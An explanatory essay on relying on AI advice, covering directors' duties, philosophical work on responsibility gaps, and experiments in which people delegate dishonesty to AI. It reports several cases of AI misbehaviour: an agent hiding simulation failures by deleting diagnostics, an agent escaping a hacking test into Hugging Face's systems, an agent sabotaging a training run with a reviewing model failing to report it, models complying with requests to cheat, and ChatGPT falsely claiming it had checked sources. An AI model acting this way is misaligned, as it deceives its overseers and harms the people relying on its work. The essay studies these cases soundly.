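| Whom or what directors may rely on | Company records; officers, employees and board committees; any other person with relevant expertise | Employees; professional advisers and experts; other directors and officers; committees they do not sit on | Someone to whom the board has delegated a power |
| Conditions | Good faith; for outsiders, a reasonable belief that the matter is within their expertise, and reasonable care by the company in selecting them | Good faith; for employees and experts, reasonable grounds to believe them competent; an independent assessment by the director | Reasonable grounds to believe throughout that the delegate will respect directors' duties; a reasonable belief, after any inquiry the circumstances call for, that the delegate is reliable and competent |
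| Effect | Protection for the director | The court presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise | The director is not responsible for what the delegate does; otherwise she answers as if the board had done it |

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court said that shareholders can overcome the state's protection for directors who rely on experts by showing, for instance, that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, or that an issue was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. Australia's section 189 is more explicit about what the director must contribute, requiring her to assess the advice in light of what she knows about the company.

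In September 2007 the directors of Centro, an Australian property group, approved annual accounts that listed about 1.5 billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about 1.75 billion US dollars. The accounts of a related trust misclassified another 500 million Australian dollars of debt. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide how far the directors could rely on managers and experts to get the accounts right.

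Justice Middleton accepted that the directors were intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts. Nobody suggested that they had been dishonest. But the law required them to approve the accounts, so each director had to read and understand the documents and compare them with what they knew about the company. They knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, and the judge thought that a careful reader would have easily spotted the omissions. He found that all of them had breached their duties. The Australian legal publisher Cleardocs concludes that directors cannot delegate responsibility for approving accounts. Directors who read only an AI system's summary of the accounts would probably breach their duties for the same reason.

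### Whether an AI output qualifies

Judges and legislators developed these rules with human advisers in mind. Under *Hedley Byrne*, somebody has to assume responsibility for the advice, and if a chatbot gives it, the obvious candidate is the provider. But a provider that offers a general chatbot to millions of people looks much more like someone addressing the world at large than like Easipower's bank. Under *Caparo*, it can argue that nobody on its staff knew about the credit manager's order. She might reasonably answer that she typed the amount and the purpose into the chatbot herself, but she would still need the court to treat text processed by the provider's software as something the provider knew. Her argument would be much stronger if the provider had sold the wholesaler a product for assessing trade credit, because it would then have known who would rely on the output and why. People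 harmed by an AI output may also have other kinds of claim.

The medical rule is easier to apply. A treating doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient remains responsible, just as she would after informally asking a colleague. *Warren* concerned a doctor's professional duties, so it does not directly establish what a provider owes. But a hospital that let an AI system refuse admissions would be using it to do Dinter's job, and could hardly call the refusals informal advice.

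Laws that protect directors who rely on advice may not cover advice from an AI system, because they refer to people. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq argues that Delaware's statute presupposes a person who can exercise professional judgment and take on legal responsibility, which an AI system is not. Directors would therefore have to rely on the people who use the system and check its output. California's equivalent rule causes the same difficulty because, as JD Supra points out, it protects reliance only on specified kinds of people. Australia's section 189 likewise refers to employees, advisers and other human sources. Section 190 applies when the board delegates to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". A board that lets an AI agent act has arguably not delegated a power in that sense, and would have to defend installing the agent as its own decision.

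A director might respond that Delaware's statute also protects reliance on the company's records, and that an AI-generated report in the company's files is one of them. This is plausible for a table of monthly sales, which accounting software has produced for decades, but much less so for a recommendation to buy a competitor. She might also argue that "person" usually includes companies in law, so the AI provider could be the expert that her company selected with care. But the provider supplied software and never considered whether the company should buy the competitor.

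Her most persuasive argument starts from the rule's purpose, which is to let directors use better information than they could gather themselves. If testing shows that a system predicts defaults more accurately than the available experts, withholding protection might push boards towards worse evidence. The reply is that experts offer more than accuracy, since they put their names to their opinions and can be questioned about them or sued. Courts could still give weight to a system's record when they judge whether a director was careful, but extending the statutory protection to reliance on AI systems looks like a job for legislators.

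A board can use AI within these rules if a competent person takes responsibility for the result. Suppose the finance director uses an AI system to forecast cash flow, tests the forecast and presents it as his own. The other directors are relying on a report from an officer, which the statutes allow. If they know that he forwarded the output without testing it, they are no longer relying on his judgment.

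A director who falls outside these provisions is not automatically liable. She loses the defence they provide and has to show in the ordinary way that she took proper care, and a well-tested AI output may help her do so. Courts have had little occasion to apply directors' duties to AI. In May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. Such claims concern supervision rather than reliance on advice, but a ruling might have indicated what judges expect of directors who use AI.

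### The three advisers compared

The credit manager is an employee, so the directors' rules do not apply to her, but her finance director could reasonably ask her the same questions. The table combines the conditions from the cases and statutes. It assumes that the analyst wrote his opinion for this order and added no disclaimer, and that the chatbot is a general-purpose product.

| Condition | Colleague at lunch | Analyst | Chatbot |
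|---|---|---|---|
| A person or firm gave the advice | Met | Met | Unmet: the provider supplied the system but gave no opinion of its own on this customer |
| The adviser accepted responsibility for it | Probably unmet, because the conversation was casual | Met | Unmet, unless the provider agreed to |
| The adviser knew what the advice was for | Unmet: he did not know about the 200,000 euros | Met | Doubtful, even if she typed in the details |
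| She had good grounds to think the source competent | Met only if she knew he had relevant experience | Met if she checked his qualifications and record | Met only if she had evidence of its accuracy on similar customers |
| She or her firm selected the source with care | Unmet: he happened to be at lunch | Met if they compared him with others or took references | Met only if the wholesaler tested it for this use |
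| She assessed the advice herself | Met only if she read the accounts | Met only if she compared his report with the accounts and her own records | Met only if she read the accounts as well as pasting them in |

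## What an AI adviser cannot take on

The legal obstacles to relying on a chatbot as one would on an analyst might not last, because laws change and a provider could promise to take responsibility for its system. Some philosophers think the difference doesn't depend only on current law, because an analyst who reads the accounts also vouches for his conclusion and can answer questions about it a year later. He takes care partly because a bad opinion could damage his reputation. He may also have a licence, and insurance that would pay the wholesaler if he was negligent.

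### Vouching for a claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that an AI system cannot vouch for anything. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Asserting something is an action, which commits the speaker to defend the claim with reasons and to accept what follows from it.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make a commitment of this kind.
3. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does.
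4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs do not in themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do something.

The account of assertion comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper has to accept that it conducts electricity, and can't also call it aluminium. These commitments also cover what the speaker does. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire hasn't really made that claim, because the child has no idea that it is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run.

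Sparrow and Flenady defend the third premise, that machines cannot be responsible, by arguing that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse or suffering punishment. We could never tell, they say, whether something that looked like a filing cabinet was doing either. They admit that this reason is controversial, but their overall argument works with any other reason for accepting the premise, and most people who write about AI ethics accept it.

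The conclusion sounds too strong, since people learn things from machines all the time. Sparrow and Flenady answer with another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener who knows the parrot's record can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell, but she is relying on her knowledge of that record and the parrot hasn't told her anything. Sparrow and Flenady say people overlook this with machines because a manufacturer, a regulator or an experienced user has nearly always vouched for the machine already.

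The person who vouches for the system need not be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that she has a record of good judgment and has watched it perform reliably. But if she is challenged, she can't refer the challenger to the system in the way the manager could refer the finance director to her colleague. Relying on the system might excuse her for being wrong, but it doesn't justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that an organisation may unjustly hold someone responsible for outputs that she never vouched for and cannot check.

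The parrot example shows that their conclusion needs a qualification. An AI output can be good evidence, provided somebody knows enough about the system to treat its output as evidence. That person could be the credit manager herself, if she has compared the chatbot's past answers with customers' later payments.

### Answering for it later

A chatbot will also produce reasons if someone asks why it recommended approval. Sparrow and Flenady accept that systems such as ChatGPT can work out some of what follows from a claim, but object that ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to stop. An AI agent that classifies a customer as insolvent can also block the customer's order, which weakens the first part of this objection, but the agent still isn't responsible if it fails to block the order.

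The reasons a chatbot gives may also be worthless. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) describes two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the decisions were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Many newer systems can search databases, so this failure is easier to avoid. But if a finance director questions the chatbot months after a default, the provider may have changed the system. Unless the wholesaler kept a record of the original exchange, the director will get a newly generated explanation of the old recommendation. An analyst may misremember or lie, but he was present when the advice was given and would face consequences if the director caught him lying.

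Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that conversation with chatbots creates its own kind of responsibility gap. Speech acts, such as asserting, promising and ordering, are things people do by speaking, and they normally create duties towards particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend, rather than the general public, a good reason for saying so. Löhr imagines a household assistant called Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning after it is bought. It gives its owner, who is in Amsterdam, the time of a film in Hong Kong, then apologises and promises to be more careful. The owner seems to have a complaint, but the assistant cannot owe him anything, and Löhr thinks that no human being does either.

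Löhr sees two ways out. We could broaden the idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or we could conclude that chatbots do not really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. The second option seems less of a problem than he suggests. People say that a clock "says" noon without supposing that it owes them the truth, and Löhr allows that we might explain speech acts in other terms. Magnus discusses Fintan Mallory's proposal that people who talk to chatbots are playing a kind of make-believe. That would explain why a chatbot's apology can feel like a real one even though it gives nobody a claim against the chatbot.

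### Whether a company is the real speaker

Several philosophers answer more simply that a chatbot speaks for somebody else. Nickel wrote in 2013, in a passage Löhr quotes, that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a system's outputs as speech on behalf of the engineers who designed it.

Löhr holds Amazon responsible when the assistant is only taking an order. If a customer uses Alexa to buy chocolate from Amazon and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer the chocolate. Löhr does not hold Amazon responsible when the owner asks the assistant to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians may find nothing wrong with the device, and will point out that it is still learning and that the manual warned about mistakes. Löhr argues that Amazon is responsible for selling a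 product that works as described, but not for each thing the product says.

But his example depends on that warning. A company that tells customers to expect errors has declined to vouch for individual answers, much as Heller did when it marked its bank reference "without responsibility". Another company could vouch for its system's answers, since nothing about the technology prevents a provider from accepting responsibility for an output. How the law treats a provider's terms is a separate matter.

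A provider can usually vouch sensibly only for its system's general performance. Suppose it publishes a test in which 95 percent of the customers its system rated safe paid in full. The wholesaler's customer gets the same rating and defaults. The published result may still be true, and the provider can answer for how it ran the test and whether the test included firms like this one. The analyst wrote that this particular customer would pay, so he has to explain why he was wrong.

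The deployer can more plausibly be treated as the speaker when it uses a chatbot to talk to outsiders. If the wholesaler lets a chatbot write to its customers, they can reasonably treat the messages as coming from the wholesaler. That doesn't help the credit manager, because the wholesaler is her employer, and if it also vouches for the chatbot's advice to her, it is relying on its own word.

### Consequences that fall on other people

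An analyst tempted to skip the notes to the accounts knows that missing a large debt could lose him a client. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that AI systems are under no such pressure. People decide how to act knowing that institutions can investigate them for misusing authority and limit what they may do in future. Engineers can retrain an AI system that has caused harm, restrict its tools or switch it off, but it has no career or professional standing to lose, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch the accountability asymmetry.

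He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. Either would complete the task but hide evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist might take the same shortcut, but she would know that she could face consequences for it later.

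DeBardeleben also discusses an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent. No person directed each one, but OpenAI had instructed the system to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to describing the system as having gone rogue, because this draws attention away from OpenAI's choices.

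DeBardeleben partly accepts the reply that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment, and that we instead hold manufacturers and operators responsible, which gives them a reason to make it safe. He says his own argument depends on this. But the threat of a lawsuit against a company does not by itself stop an agent from deleting a diagnostic. The company has to turn its liability into controls that work beforehand, such as narrow permissions and reversible changes. He also wants someone or something other than the agent to review what it proposes. A second AI model may not be enough. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to, and the AI model reviewing the record shared the objection and did not report the sabotage.

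A harder objection is that training already does much of what deterrence does. Developers penalise bad behaviour before they release a system, which changes how it acts afterwards. DeBardeleben classes this as engineering feedback, since the penalty changes the system without giving it anything to lose. The distinction seems less important to someone who only wants the task done properly, but it matters more in situations the developers didn't anticipate. A person can consider how his employer would react, and has a reason to care. An AI system may predict the reaction just as well, but on DeBardeleben's account it could still take a shortcut if its task rewards finishing strongly enough.

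DeBardeleben accepts that a future AI system could in principle develop a lasting interest in continuing to operate or in keeping a good reputation, and that penalties might then influence it much as they influence people. He writes that most current systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that language models often keep no memory between uses unless developers add it. He also doubts that creating such interests would make systems safer. A system that wanted to preserve its authority might hide its defects or resist being switched off. Penalties would deter it only if people could impose them reliably without giving it new reasons to evade control.

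DeBardeleben makes an argument and does not measure how much the pressure on people improves their decisions. He concedes that this pressure is often weak and not always fair. The asymmetry therefore shows only that the wholesaler can't count on the threat of dismissal to make an AI agent careful, not that an AI system is more dangerous than a person in the same job.

A licence shows that a human adviser passed an examination, and it adds to the pressure on him because a professional body can take it away. An AI system might do well in the same examination, but it would have no livelihood to lose if it later gave negligent advice. A regulator can approve a product and withdraw the approval, but the manufacturer then bears the loss. The adviser's insurance is much easier to replace, because a provider or deployer can buy cover for its own liability. A wholesaler that lost money by giving a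 customer credit on bad advice mainly needs somebody to pay, and the insurer would do so without having any view on whether the customer should have received credit.

### The responsibility gap

The oldest part of this debate is about blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual shows who has control. The operator is responsible for what happens when the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. For example, someone who burns her house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

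Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement. In Matthias's best-known example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift had adjusted its own program to suit the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. People often cannot supervise such machines effectively, because many of them work too fast or have better information than the supervisor. Matthias thinks society cannot do without these machines, and concludes that they will cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

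In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could fairly be held responsible for a war crime, rejected all three, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Many chatbots do not fit Matthias's description very well, because they change only when the provider updates them instead of learning continuously from each customer. But nobody can predict a chatbot's answer to every possible request. Magnus points out that its answers can still vary with the topic, the wording and the earlier conversation.

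*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The table lists all four, with examples from trade credit.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An agent approves a bad customer because of an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to other people | The manager cannot say why the system rated the customer safe |
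| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to a public forum | A state export bank refuses credit using a contractor's secret system |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | The staff who install the agent think only about the time it will save |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that these gaps are not all new. Large bureaucracies produced some of them without AI, and a simple automated system can too if enough departments and contractors feed data into it. The gaps also need different remedies. Software that explains a credit score may help the manager justify her decision, but it won't make the people who install the agent care about its mistakes.

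### Reasons to doubt the gap

Sceptics can use one of Matthias's own examples. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias agrees that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. If we can accept that, it is not obvious why a learning lift is so much more troubling. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise, compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone involved took reasonable precautions. They accept a gap in blame if a technology reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and its makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible.

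Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what reasonable precautions are. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but people are still arguing about what counts as reasonable care in designing and using AI. The reply is good, but it suggests that better standards could close much of the gap.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and argues that being in command can make a superior responsible. Similarly, the credit manager may be unable to predict which customers an agent will approve, but she can decide whether it approves any, and up to what limit.

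Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technology. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by considering emotions such as resentment. On this view, resenting an AI system is misplaced, just like being angry with a car for breaking down, so AI systems do not undermine our practice of holding people responsible.

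In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when they occur, and that the main worries about their effects are weaker than they look. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that gaps give people less incentive to take care, because they can always excuse themselves, and make victims less likely to receive compensation. But a legislator could deal with both effects by making the deployer pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

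The sceptics are right that when AI is involved, someone can usually be held responsible for something. Löhr mentions Elaine Herzberg, who in 2018 became the first person to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Philosophers have used her death as a standard example of a responsibility gap, yet the person in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. A wholesaler that knows it cannot predict an agent's mistakes should consider that before giving the agent a limit of 200,000 euros. Matthias himself says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings.

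A loss can still occur without anyone deserving blame, as it could before AI. The lack of an explanation is harder to dismiss, because a manager who is fully responsible for installing a system may have no idea why it approved a particular customer.

### Whose values the tool expresses

Zeiser, a philosopher at Leibniz University Hannover, argues that when AI systems support decisions rather than make them, it becomes difficult to find a person whose value judgments a decision reflects. He calls this a problem of "decision ownership". It can arise even when everyone knows who the decision owner is, because the priorities behind the decision may not be theirs.

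Another of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers judged that missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm, so they built it to miss cancers very rarely and accepted more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. A doctor who follows the system applies the designers' judgment, even if she would have struck a different balance.

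The same thing can happen with credit, where the effect can be calculated. Suppose a tool displays "approve" whenever it puts the probability of payment above 0.75. That threshold is right only if a default costs three times what a sale earns, because 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3. But when the goods cost the wholesaler 180,000 euros and sell for 200,000, a default costs nine times what a sale earns. The tool displays "approve" for a customer with an 80 percent chance of paying, although the wholesaler would lose an average of 20,000 euros on such orders (0.8 × 20,000 − 0.2 × 180,000). If the goods cost only 120,000 euros, the tool makes the opposite mistake and doesn't display "approve" for a customer with a 70 percent chance of paying, although such orders would earn an average of 20,000 euros (0.7 × 80,000 − 0.3 × 120,000).

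Nobody at the wholesaler chose to treat a default as three times as bad as a lost sale, and the provider may have picked 0.75 because it suited an average client. A tool that displayed only the probability would leave the manager to apply her own figures. Zeiser argues that even descriptive information can raise the problem, though less obviously. For instance, somebody had to decide whether a customer who pays four months late counts as a default. A human analyst makes assumptions like these too, but the manager can ask him to change them for her order, whereas she may not know that the tool contains any.

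### Thermometers and forecasts

People rely every day on instruments that cannot vouch for their readings or feel remorse for errors, as a nurse relies on a thermometer. Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, gives the example of taking an umbrella whenever a website forecasts more than a 30 percent chance of rain. If he gets wet on a day with a lower forecast, he is responsible, because he chose the rule and accepted the risk. He adds that one advantage of an explicit rule over deciding by instinct each morning is that he can check how well it works.

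The comparison is stronger if an AI system is also more accurate than the available advisers, and DeBardeleben accepts that many systems will outperform many people. As with company directors, preferring a human adviser could then mean relying on worse evidence. Many human advisers also never have to answer for their advice, such as the colleague at lunch, who could be wrong about ten customers in a row without anyone noticing.

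This is a strong case against requiring a human adviser. It also shows that whether someone will answer for the advice often matters more than who or what produced it. The manager can responsibly rely on advice in either case, but if no one else will answer for it, she has to supply the whole defence herself.

How hard it is to judge a system's reliability depends on the system. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can state its likely error. Magnus argues that no single figure could describe a chatbot's reliability, and that many of the usual ways of checking a source work badly on one. A chatbot can write in a fluent, professional style about anything, whereas that style normally suggests that a human writer knows the subject. Testing a source on familiar questions can also mislead. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science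 well, then get a closely related but obscure thesis badly wrong. He used a version from 2023, and newer systems may do better on his questions, but a user would still need to test them on the kind of question she means to ask.

A system built to predict defaults is much closer to a weather forecast, because the wholesaler can compare its predictions with what customers did. Suppose the manager approves expensive orders whenever the system puts the probability of payment above 0.9. If customers rated 0.92 pay 92 percent of the time, she makes an average of 4,000 euros on each of those orders. If they pay only 85 percent of the time, she loses an average of 10,000 euros. The system displays 0.92 in both cases, so when the finance director asks why she relied on it, she needs to know how often customers with that rating paid.

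## How people behave and share blame when a machine replaces a person

A credit manager cannot make an AI system answer for her decision, but she may feel less responsible when she uses one, and other people may blame her differently if the customer defaults. Psychologists and economists have tested both possibilities, mostly by paying people small sums to make decisions in a laboratory or online. Their experiments with machines build on earlier ones in which people delegated to each other.

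### Being selfish through someone else

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had participants decide repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient who had no say. Some participants decided for themselves, while others hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants could change agents between rounds, so they could switch to one who shared less without making a selfish choice themselves or asking anyone else to make one.

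*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied how people react to an unfair decision when it has been delegated. In groups of four, the first participant could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for himself and a second participant and 1 point each for the other two. He could also let the second participant choose. The other two could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the first participant delegated and the second chose the unfair split, they mainly punished the second. Participants delegated more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that they expected delegating to shift the punishment away from them.

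Blame moved in that experiment although the first participant had no less to explain, since he knew that his delegate would gain from the unfair split and still let the delegate choose. Blame can move without a transfer of responsibility because it is a reaction to what people can see of someone's intentions. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) draws on the psychological theory of attribution, which holds that people judge bad conduct more harshly when it seems to come from the person's own character and intentions than from outside pressure. Someone who delegates has shown less of his intentions than someone who picks the unfair split.

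Suppose the credit manager tells her deputy that the department badly needs more sales this quarter, and he approves a customer who defaults. The finance director sees the deputy's name on the approval and is angry with him. The director can still ask the manager why she pressured her deputy, and she still owes an answer. If the director never asks, she avoids the consequences of her part in the loss and has little reason to behave differently next quarter.

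### Telling a machine to cheat

An AI agent gives people another way to get a result without openly choosing it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 experiments, most of which used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one US cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

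In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple computer program report them. Those who delegated instructed the program in one of three ways. The last column of the table gives a comparable choice for a credit manager whose bonus is tied to sales and who wants a weak customer to look sound.

| Method | What cheating required | Honest participants | Comparable choice in the credit department |
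|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Typing in a false number | About 95% | Entering a false credit score |
| Explicit rules | Telling the program which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% | Telling the agent which false score to give late payers |
| Training data | Choosing example reports that included false ones | About 50% | Training the agent on the files of a colleague who inflated scores |
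| Goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% | Setting the agent to favour sales over accuracy |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the delegation groups report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated with each of the three methods, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. This gives no sign that people delegated in order to cheat. Those who delegated were about as honest as the delegators in the first study.

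Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. A participant who writes a rule that reports every 1 as a 6 has to state the lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and tell himself that he never asked for false reports. The researchers expected participants who wrote explicit rules to be about as honest as those who did not delegate, so the fall in honesty from 95 to 75 percent surprised them.

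The 15 percent figure needs some care, because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so about 14 percent of people would have looked honest if everyone had turned the dial at random. But random turning would also have put only one in seven at the profit end, and many more than that chose it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, more than 84 percent of the dial group cheated, and between a third and a half of these cheated as much as they could. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

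These two studies did not include a human agent, so they cannot show whether the vague instruction or the machine made people less honest. People also give vague instructions to other people, as when a sales director tells a team to hit a target "whatever it takes". Hamman and colleagues got a similar result with human agents, which suggests that vagueness explains much of the effect. The practical difference is that software designers decide how vague an instruction to a machine can be, and a company can buy an agent designed to accept vague ones.

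### Whether the agent goes along with it

Köbis and colleagues compared machines with people directly by asking 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary English for both a human agent and a chatbot. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent.

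The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Almost all agents, human and AI, complied with requests to be honest. When the writer wanted full cheating, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck press release. The gap persisted when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for the chatbot, so differences in wording do not explain it.

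A later study used a tax return instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human agent to declare 85 percent. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers note that two percentage points would matter to a tax authority. Independent raters who read the instructions could not see a difference.

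When participants wanted to declare no income, 26 percent of the human agents and 61 percent of the machine agents complied. Human and machine agents declared the full income equally often, in 35 percent of cases. The difference in compliance arose because 39 percent of the human agents declared part of the income, compared with only 4 percent of the machine agents.

A person asked to do something dishonest can limit the damage even by complying only in part. If a credit manager asks her deputy to inflate a customer's score, the deputy may refuse, inflate it less than she wanted, or call the finance director. An AI agent that does as she asks removes that obstacle, so the outcome depends more on her instruction. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which would help the finance director if he knew to look at the agent's settings.

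The researchers also tried to stop the machines from cheating by adding one of three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. They put the message either in the system instructions, which the company running a chatbot normally controls, or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. All six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die-roll task, but three newer models still usually complied with requests to cheat unless the ban was at the end of the request. A wholesaler could write such a ban only for misconduct it had anticipated, and would have to add the ban to requests written by the people it was trying to restrain.

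The newer models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Without any added message, Llama complied with 79 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other two complied with 98 percent. Developers have released many models since, so these rates may not apply to the agents companies use now. The findings about the people giving instructions are less likely to become outdated, because they came partly from experiments with programs much simpler than any chatbot.

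In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, as Hamman and colleagues' participants had drifted towards mean ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But after trying every arrangement, 74 percent of participants in both the die-roll and the tax study said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. The researchers suggest always letting people choose not to delegate, or making that the default.

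### Sharing responsibility with an adviser

The participants who delegated were giving orders, whereas *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) studied people who received advice. The researchers asked 1,817 participants to roll a die in private and report the result for a possible payment of between 50 pence and £3. Some first read advice to be honest or to cheat, written either by another person or by GPT-J, a fairly small language model from 2021.

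An honest group would have reported 3.5 on average. Participants who got no advice reported 3.98, and those who read advice to cheat reported about 4.6, whether a person or a machine had written it. Advice to be honest made no difference. Telling participants whether the advice came from a person or a machine also made no difference, although regulators often propose this kind of disclosure as a safeguard.

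The researchers then asked participants to divide responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). Participants who knew who had advised them took most of the responsibility themselves. Their average answer was 28 when the adviser was an AI text generator and 27 when it was a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra tested whether other people see it the same way. First, 51 people and GPT-4 wrote advice. Next, 60 decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points (worth £4) and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, they read advice to be selfish, advice to be generous, or no advice. Finally, 633 evaluators, chosen to represent the US population, decided how much to punish the decision-makers. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20, with each point spent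 taking three from the decision-maker. The researchers carried out a random selection of these punishments with real money.

The evaluators also rated responsibility on the same scale from 0 to 100. The table gives their average reactions to decision-makers who kept everything.

| Advice the selfish decision-maker had read | Points spent on punishment | Adviser's responsibility (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
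| None | 5.41 | Not applicable |
| A person advised selfishness | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| AI advised selfishness | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| A person advised generosity | 6.21 | 15.9 |
| AI advised generosity | 6.03 | 16.6 |

Selfish advice lowered the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice raised it by about an eighth. Punishment did not depend on whether the adviser was a human or an AI, although the researchers had predicted that a human adviser would draw more blame away from the decision-maker. With selfish advice, the data are compatible with a true difference between the two of at most about a third of a point on the 20-point scale.

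The ratings of responsibility did differ, but only by about two points out of 100 when the decision-maker had followed the advice, and Leib and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They suggest several reasons why the difference did not show up in the punishments. The evaluators may not have wanted to pay to act on such a small difference. The rating scale also made them think about both parties, whereas they could punish only the decision-maker. They also knew which option the advice favoured but did not read it, so they could not tell how persuasive it was.

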